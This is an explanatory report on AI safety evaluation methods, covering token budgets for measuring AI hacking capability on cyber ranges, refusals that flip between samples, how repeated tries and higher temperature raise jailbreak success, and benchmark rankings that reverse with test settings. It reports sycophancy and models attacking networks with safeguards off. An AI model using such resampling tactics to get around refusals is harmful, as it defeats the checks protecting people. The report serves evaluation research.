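Policymakers often see agent results as a time horizon, a measure that the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks and UK AISI for hacking. The evaluator first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In its usual form, the curve for a task that takes a human time t is

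p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^k),

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p(t) is 0.8, which works out at h ÷ 4^(1/k). If k is 1 and the model succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is two hours. The horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model runs.

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 80% horizons at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February, the institute had estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, later scored well above that trend.

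UK AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, re-estimated the horizons at 50 million tokens, a twentyfold increase in the budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The frontier horizon rose sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14, or by a factor of about 1.6 for each doubling of the budget.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a long run than older ones. If growth with a 4.7-month doubling time became 60% faster, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This calculation only illustrates how large the difference can be, because the 4.7 months come from a longer period than the 60%.

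Independent work on hacking tasks also suggests that larger token budgets raise measured capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that put the 50% time horizon of two leading models at about three hours, with a budget of 2 million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of these findings, the horizon of one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. The failures got a second attempt but lucky successes were not retested, so some of the rise probably came from the extra attempt rather than the larger budget.

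### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time the task takes people, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The token count grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Wasteful runs don't explain the pattern, because the comparison uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task.

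If an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, a cap of 2.5 million is more than enough for a one-hour task, just enough for a task of two and a half hours, and too little for a five-hour task, however skilled the agent is. Success therefore falls sharply as tasks get longer, and the evaluator underestimates the agent's time horizon. Real tasks of the same length vary widely in how many tokens they need, so the drop is more gradual, but the estimate is still biased downward.

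The institute's simulated company network, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a set of connected machines that the agent must attack in sequence. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that can complete it with a larger budget.

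### The case for a fixed cap

UK AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, although it knows the cap understates what models can do. A constant budget lets it compare models released at different times. Without the cap, the best models also succeed so often that the institute can't fit a curve showing success falling as tasks get longer. In May, its longest hacking task took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt within the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. UK AISI therefore said that horizons without the cap were impossible to calculate.

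This casts some doubt on the 14-hour figure from a few weeks later. Unless the institute had added longer tasks by then, 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite and comes from extending the fitted curve. There is strong evidence that the horizon rises with the token budget, but its value at 50 million tokens is much less certain than at 2.5 million.

A cap can also be high enough already. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budget for each benchmark with their own, taking the upper end where published budgets varied. Their average gains are easier to compare after dividing by the number of doublings:

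| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
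| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench gained little in total mainly because its budget rose by less than half a doubling. All six models were still improving there when they ran out of tokens. The two publications also appear to conflict because they start from different budgets. UK AISI reports that software scores rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues find little room for improvement on the same two software benchmarks. A limit of 1 million tokens lowers scores considerably, while a limit of 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro lowers them very little.

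The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where every model's scores stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens and raising the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model that answers a medical question without tools has nothing to check against. The scoring may also contribute, as may the rule that ended a run after three equivalent submissions. That rule ended nearly every HealthBench run, so the agents rarely used the larger budget.

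The gains may not extend to all software work either. In March, UK AISI cited METR results suggesting that success on some software tasks does not keep rising at high budgets. But its mid-2026 study cites a test in which Epoch AI asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model kept making progress with up to 1 billion tokens, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. Whether a larger budget helps seems to depend more on the task than on the field.

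The same token budget can cost very different amounts for different models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Comparing models at equal tokens is a fair way to test which uses its tokens better, but it understates what a cheap model offers someone with a fixed amount of money.

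### Cost per success

Individual runs are fairly cheap, but repeating them across many tasks is expensive. At the 50-million-token limit in the March study, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost $4,800 for a single model.

Irregular has proposed choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong and won't recover. Cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and both Irregular and UK AISI found such a minimum on their difficult tasks. UK AISI suggests that evaluators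 look for this minimum to get the best capability estimate without overspending.

However, the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be far smaller than the budget needed to show a model's highest capability. Assume for simplicity that every attempt uses its full budget. The model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million then uses an average of 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 million tokens per success at the smaller budget. That average falls to about 37 million at a budget of 3 million, then rises to 57 million at 10 million and 167 million at 50 million. An evaluator who chose the 3-million-token budget would report a success rate of about 8% for a model that can reach 30%.

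Cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker would find economical, but not to the most a model can do. Pooling tasks makes it an even poorer guide to maximum capability, because cheap successes on easier tasks dominate the total. If a model solves a task only after 10 million tokens, the task has no cost per success at 2.5 million, since there are no successes to divide by. At $10 per attempt, a 30% success rate comes to about $33 per success, which is well above the minimum but would not deter many attackers.

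The cost of a successful run is a different figure because it leaves out the money spent on failed runs, so a model that fails nine times out of ten could still look cheap on this measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs cost substantially less with that model than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same assumed price per token.

### Budgets in the latest tests

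UK AISI now says it tests frontier models at several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving new tasks. Its published results still use different budgets for different tests. The July comparison of open and closed models allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts each, and 100 million per run on the cyber ranges. When the institute repeated the hacking comparison at 50 million tokens on its full suite of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. The estimate that open models were about four to five months behind on these tasks therefore did not depend on the 2.5 million token cap.

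*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives 100 million tokens as the standard limit on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. In May, UK AISI had written that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, so even tests at the standard limit may understate what such a model can do.

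The most recent test, from 1 December 2026, used a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. The abstract of the full report, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives no token budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the model's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, and notes that a setup error gave it a head start. A larger budget could not have raised the Astra models' success rates. The budget matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have failed because it lacked the skill or because it ran out of tokens.

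## Refusals that change from one sample to the next

Even with enough room to answer, a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, because the serving software usually draws each token at random. Many safety benchmarks run each question only once, so they record only one of the model's possible replies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how much this matters by sending the same harmful requests to four small open models many times.

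### Twenty replies to the same request

Larsen used 876 harmful prompts, four temperatures and five random seeds, so each model answered each prompt 20 times, for 70,080 replies in all. There was no system prompt, and top-p and top-k were off. The first version of the paper lists the source of the prompts as a collection called BeaverTails, but a later revision lists AdvBench and HarmBench.

A judge model sorted each reply into one of three categories: refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance. Larsen then gave each prompt a Safety Stability Index:

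stability index = replies in the most common category ÷ all replies.

One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so its index is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The index runs from about a third to 1, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The flip rate is a simpler measure: the share of prompts whose replies do not all fall into the same category. With the temperature fixed and only the seed changing, the flip rates were:

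| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Over all 20 replies, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. A model can refuse often and still be inconsistent. Qwen 3 refused most often (92.5% of replies) and had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused least often (78.6%) and had the lowest. Decoding is one of several settings that can change which model looks safer.

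The three categories make the flip rates look more alarming than they are. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. So for more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model only moved between refusing and giving partial help.

The judge also adds noise. Larsen's comparisons between models rely on Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter probably removes some real flips too, since judges disagree most about borderline replies.

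The revision checks the judge's consistency more directly. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, that would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same check found only one mixed set in 643. Judge noise may therefore explain much of Qwen's flip rate at temperature 0 but very little of Llama's. It can't easily explain why Llama's rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased.

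### Which requests flip

Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Of 112 such prompts, 89.3% were unstable, and the models complied 45.9% of the time. The unstable share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation, and zero for self-harm, although there were only 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword search, so they are rough.

Responses were slightly more stable for prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb", and slightly less stable for prompts of several sentences. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's responses flip on the most dangerous requests. But 22% of the 118 hacking prompts is still about 26 requests for which a single reply is weak evidence of how the model usually responds.

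### What one sample can miss

If a model complies with a request with probability p each time and the tries are independent, it refuses k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one compliance in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of compliance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
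| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a model has a 5% chance of complying with each of 100 harmful prompts, an evaluator who tries each prompt once will see about five compliances. The average rate of 5% is correct, but it doesn't show that the other 95 prompts are safe. Someone who tried each prompt 20 times would get at least one compliant response to about 64 of them.

Several refusals in a row are weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. A model that complies 45% of the time has a 5% chance of refusing five times in a row. If a model complies 5% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

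Replies from a real service may not be independent, for example because they come from the same server under the same load. In that case, extra tries reveal less than the formula implies.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. In the first version of the paper, Larsen reported that three samples would match the majority label from all 20 replies more than 97% of the time. In the revision, Larsen lowered this figure to 95.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and reported 97.8% for ten samples. When the temperature was held fixed, a single reply matched the majority label from five replies for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

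These figures are about finding the majority label. A prompt that draws 18 refusals and two compliances counts as a refusal, but a persistent user needs only one of those two compliant replies. Larsen also estimated that such a user would need a median of two tries across the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliance. Larsen takes this as a risk even for prompts that models usually refuse, but a median of two tries means that in about half of these combinations the model complied at least half the time. The calculation leaves out the other 87% of combinations, in which the model never complied in 20 tries.

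### Average rates and worst cases

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers use "attack success rate" for two different quantities. The average rate is the share of single replies that are harmful. It measures how often someone who asks once will get a harmful reply, and a company can multiply it by its traffic to estimate how many harmful replies it sends. The at-least-once rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of k replies is harmful. It measures what a person who keeps trying can get. Comparing one model's average rate with another's at-least-once rate is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

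The average rate can't be converted into the at-least-once rate without knowing how the risk is spread over the prompts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, a study of reasoning models, provide the data to show this. They sent 60 harmful prompts to each model five times at the developer's usual settings. They reported both the average share of safe replies and the share of prompts for which all five were safe. The last column below is the fifth power of the average, which is what the second measure would be if every prompt carried the same risk:

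| Model | Safe replies, average | All five safe | All five safe, if risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 97.0% | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 72.7% | 41.7% | 20.3% |
| R1-8B (a small distilled version of R1) | 47.7% | 18.3% | 2.5% |

The share of prompts that get five safe replies out of five is in every case higher than it would be if all prompts carried equal risk, because some prompts almost always get safe replies and others almost never do. It is still far below the average share of safe replies. Kimi's replies were safe 72.7% of the time, yet 58% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe reply in five.

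Worst-case rates are also sensitive to the judge's errors, because each additional sample is another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to an old Llama 2 model 100 times each at the software's default temperature. When they scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, the model complied at least once with every request. When they used a language model that also judged how specific and convincing each answer was, the model complied at least once with half of the requests. Some of the replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

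Average rates vary much less between runs than results for individual prompts. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents, ran a sample of two cases from each of 30 categories three times and found that the overall success rate barely changed. The number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs for 16 categories, but at least one result changed in each of the other 14. One run over many prompts is therefore often enough to estimate the average, but not to determine the result for a particular prompt.

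### What temperature does to safety

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that decoding settings alone can make open models more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the work on two Llama 2 models, the average success rate on a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made compliance less likely on many prompts but raised its chance from almost zero to a small one on others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average. Over 49 tries, though, even a small chance of compliance on each try made at least one success much more likely.

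In early 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that they became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. For one of the models, the share of prompts for which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Part of this fall may reflect more varied replies, since the measure drops when the same number of unsafe replies is spread over more prompts.

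Newer work mostly finds a modest effect at ordinary temperatures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled one small Gemma model 100 times per prompt. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a fuller version of the study, says that gibberish counts as a failure, so the rise may not all come from harmful replies. Incoherence can also lower the measured rate of compliance. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B complied least at temperature 1, in 3.0% of replies, and suspects that some of its replies were too garbled to help anyone.

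Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) screened out incoherent text in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. For each of seven open models, they took the prompts the model refused at temperature 0 and drew ten new replies to each prompt at each of three higher temperatures. At temperature 1, between 3.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 17.2% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 14.5% (Gemma 4 12B) to 38.2% (Gemma 4 E4B). On average, 91.9% of individual replies at temperature 2 were still refusals. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so a reply that was not a refusal was not always harmful.

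Llama 3.1 8B looks far more stable in Howard and colleagues' study than in Larsen's, where 23.6% of prompts flipped in five replies at temperature 1. The two studies used different prompts, categories and rules for removing unlikely tokens. Larsen removed none, while Howard and colleagues used a strict method for this model because its default top-p of 0.9 produced garbled text in nearly every reply at temperature 2. Top-p and top-k may therefore matter little at moderate temperatures, as Jiang and colleagues found, but a great deal at extreme ones.

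Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the software first generates the start of a reply at temperature 0. If that start looks like a refusal, the software finishes and returns the reply. Otherwise, it starts again at the higher temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, but it can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature 0.

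### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%.

The cause is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and must add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and after adding the second 0.4 it rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

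A language model computes each token's score from very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into parts and adds up in parallel. The best way to split them depends on how many requests the processor is handling at once (the batch size), so the same prompt can get slightly different scores when the service is busy than when it is quiet. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this in 2025 as a main reason why most services don't give repeatable results.

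The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that among the tokens that flipped, the median gap between the competing scores was 0.125. For scores between 16 and 32, that is one rounding step in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. If "Sorry" scores 20.125 and "Sure" scores 20, one rounding difference can remove the gap. Once a different token is chosen, the rest of the reply can change too, because the model continues from that token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found the same pattern in thousands of replies from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, where the differences were rare and clustered at a few positions in the text.

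The number format has a large effect. Bfloat16 keeps three fewer binary digits of precision than float16, another 16-bit format, so its rounding errors should be 2³ = 8 times as large. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* measured exactly that ratio. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16 across four models and five test sets. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that these probability shifts may also affect results above temperature 0, although the random draw usually matters far more there.

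Engineers can remove the problem by making the processor add in the same order whatever the batch size, though this slows it somewhat. Training a model to leave wider gaps between tokens' scores helps only partly. On grade-school mathematics problems, it cut the rate of diverging replies from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

### Can other people's requests change a refusal?

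*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests if batching can change whether a model refuses, as well as how its reply is worded. It combines four studies, all at temperature 0.

The first study compared replies to the same prompts at different batch sizes, using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored replies. The safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, and the label on ordinary capability questions changed in 0.14%. Refusals therefore appeared more than three times as likely to change as other answers. A smaller rerun on selected prompts produced a similar ratio (1.68% against 0.42%).

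Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed replies and judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour and the rest were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times in different words. This lowered the estimated rate to 0.16%, close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability questions. Much of the apparent gap may have come from the scorer, since rewording is more likely to confuse a search for refusals than a check for the letter C. Only one person reviewed the replies, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

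The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The direction of the changes was also reassuring on balance, since 159 replies went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not explain the differences. The best predictor of this share was how often a model's text changed at all when the batch size changed (a correlation of 0.909), which an evaluator can measure without a judge.

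A third study tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 replies that did change, 28 changed in the unsafe direction. That is a small number of cases, and Kadadekar could confirm only 22.1% of the time that requests had shared a batch.

In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study, on the same machine with two versions of the serving software. With the standard version, 22 labels changed again. With a version that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, neither the labels nor the wording of the replies changed. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these changes, at least for three small models on one type of processor.

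Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same batch size and software that users will get, and including capability questions as a control. Kadadekar ranks batching well below quantization as a risk, but ran the models in float16. The larger rounding errors of bfloat16 could make such flips more common.

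## Which model is safer: rankings that reverse with the test settings

Companies and researchers often cite safety benchmarks to claim that one model is safer than another, but their ranking can reverse if a test setting affects one model more than the other. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing three open models under dozens of ordinary configurations.

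### Three models, 48 configurations

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion weights each, on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen tests whether it recognises implicit hate speech. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes. XSTest tests for needless refusal. It includes both unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

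Li and colleagues varied four settings. They used four prompt templates, from a bare question to a request for step-by-step reasoning, three temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7), and zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt. They also scored answers in two ways. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and a program searches it for the chosen label. In probability scoring, the model writes nothing, and the harness checks which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. Free-form scoring gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Probability scoring needs only temperature 0, so it adds 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 probability-scoring configurations. Above temperature 0, each score is an average over five runs, which reduces the effect of variation between samples.

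For two models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N₋ the number in which B does. Then

reversal rate = min(N₊, N₋) ÷ number of configurations.

If model A beats model B in 30 of 48 configurations and loses in 18, the reversal rate is 18 ÷ 48 = 0.375. A rate of 0 means the order never reverses, and 0.5 means an even split. Someone who wanted B to look safer could choose any of the 18 configurations in which B wins, and none of them would look unusual in a published paper.

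The table gives the highest reversal rate for any pair of models and how many of the six possible rankings occurred. The last column is the average Kendall's tau over all pairs of configurations, which measures how well their rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are always the same and about 0 if they are random.

| Benchmark | Highest reversal rate | Rankings reached | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
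| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 of 6 | 0.05 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 of 6 | 0.14 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 of 6 | 0.13 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 of 6 | 0.16 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 |

On TruthfulQA, the ranking under one configuration barely predicts the ranking under another. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration. Mistral had the highest average score on XSTest, at 85.1%, compared with 80.3% for Qwen and 76.1% for Yi, but each model's score varied by about 40 points across the 48 configurations.

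Some of these configurations probably made the test invalid. All three models had the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both XSTest and ToxiGen. A model would score about that if it gave the same verdict on every item of an evenly split test.

### How much the reversals depend on unusual choices

The result for XSTest depends on the highest temperature, 0.7. Without the runs at that temperature, five of the six rankings remain. Five also remain after dropping the step-by-step template as well, so the instability does not come only from the less standard settings.

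On TruthfulQA, much of the reversal in rankings comes from mixing the two scoring methods. All 12 configurations with probability scoring gave the same ranking. With free-form scoring alone, the highest reversal rate was 0.361, and it reached 0.479 only when Li and colleagues pooled the two methods. The methods measure different things, since a model can assign the highest probability to one listed answer and still write another. For Qwen, switching the method moved the TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. On XSTest, by contrast, free-form scoring alone produced all six rankings.

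The rate also does not account for the size of the lead. With 295 questions, a model that gets one more right than another leads by 0.3 points, and this counts as much as a lead of 20 points. A high rate can therefore mean that two models are about equally good and that ranking them is a mistake.

Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand before seeing the results, based on published benchmarks and common software. This kept them from picking settings to fit a conclusion, but it does not make the 48 configurations a representative sample of what evaluators do. The rate of 0.375 is therefore not the probability that a published comparison would come out the other way.

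The models are small and date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to larger or newer ones. All three ran at 4-bit precision, as they might on a home computer. When Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the grid at 16 bits, the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. Scores typically moved by 1.7 points, although one moved by 20.7. They also used only one set of questions per benchmark. When they tried three smaller samples of the TruthfulQA questions in four configurations, the rankings did not change.

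Li and colleagues' own harness at first cut the end off prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, which removed the question from some prompts with many worked examples. They found this and seven other errors when they reviewed their code, and they reran the whole grid.

### One model in three harnesses

A model's score can change with the evaluation software even when the listed settings match. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in three widely used harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and UK AISI's Inspect. They used 16-bit precision, temperature 0, no worked examples and 300 questions in each. The highest and lowest scores were 21.7 points apart on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points apart on BBQ.

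However, the harnesses ran slightly different tests. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full text of each answer, HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the results, and Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. These methods can favour different answers. Suppose a wrong answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and the right answer has eight, each with a probability of 70%. The full texts have probabilities of 0.5³ = 12.5% and 0.7⁸ = 5.8%, so the wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter. If the harness compares letters, every option is one token long and the length of the answer has no effect.

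Each harness also drew its own 300 questions. With samples of that size, chance would rarely put three scores more than about 10 points apart, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues did not separate the causes, and they describe the three tests as non-equivalent rather than attributing the gap to the software. Two scores reported only as "Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA, temperature 0" may therefore differ by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the model if they come from different harnesses.

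### Six frontier models in four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the problem is not limited to small models. The 2024 arithmetic test, in which three institutes got different scores for one model, led Gringras to ask how much safety scores depend on test conditions. Gringras preregistered the study, putting the hypotheses and analysis plan on public record before data collection began. The study tested six leading models of early 2026 on BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and a test of refusals that combines XSTest with a similar benchmark.

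Each model answered the same 2,617 items in four setups. In the direct setup, it received only the question. The other three used scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

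This gave 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. The October 2026 revision of the paper analyses 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but were recorded under Gemini 3 Pro. A configuration error also set the output limit for the scaffolds at 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. On the refusal test, 42% of the Gemini responses with detailed logs ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of them short.

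On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold came within one point of that, but map-reduce fell to 68.6%, which amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The loss was very uneven. The table leaves out Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
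| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama rose from last place to roughly level with GPT-5.2 and Mistral, and Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Llama shrank from 18 points to 2.

The sycophancy results diverged even more. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Claude dropped from first place to third, and GPT-5.2 took the lead with 45.8%. The average across the five models changed by only 0.4 points, so a report of the average alone would have shown almost no effect.

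The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is also small because opposite effects partly cancel out. It raised TruthfulQA scores by about 4 points and lowered BBQ scores by about 7.5. The BBQ losses came from questions whose text contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The scaffold's critic had instructions to look for bias, among other faults. In a follow-up experiment, stronger instructions to check for bias made models respond more often that the answer could not be determined, even when the text stated it.

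### Was it the scaffold or the answer format?

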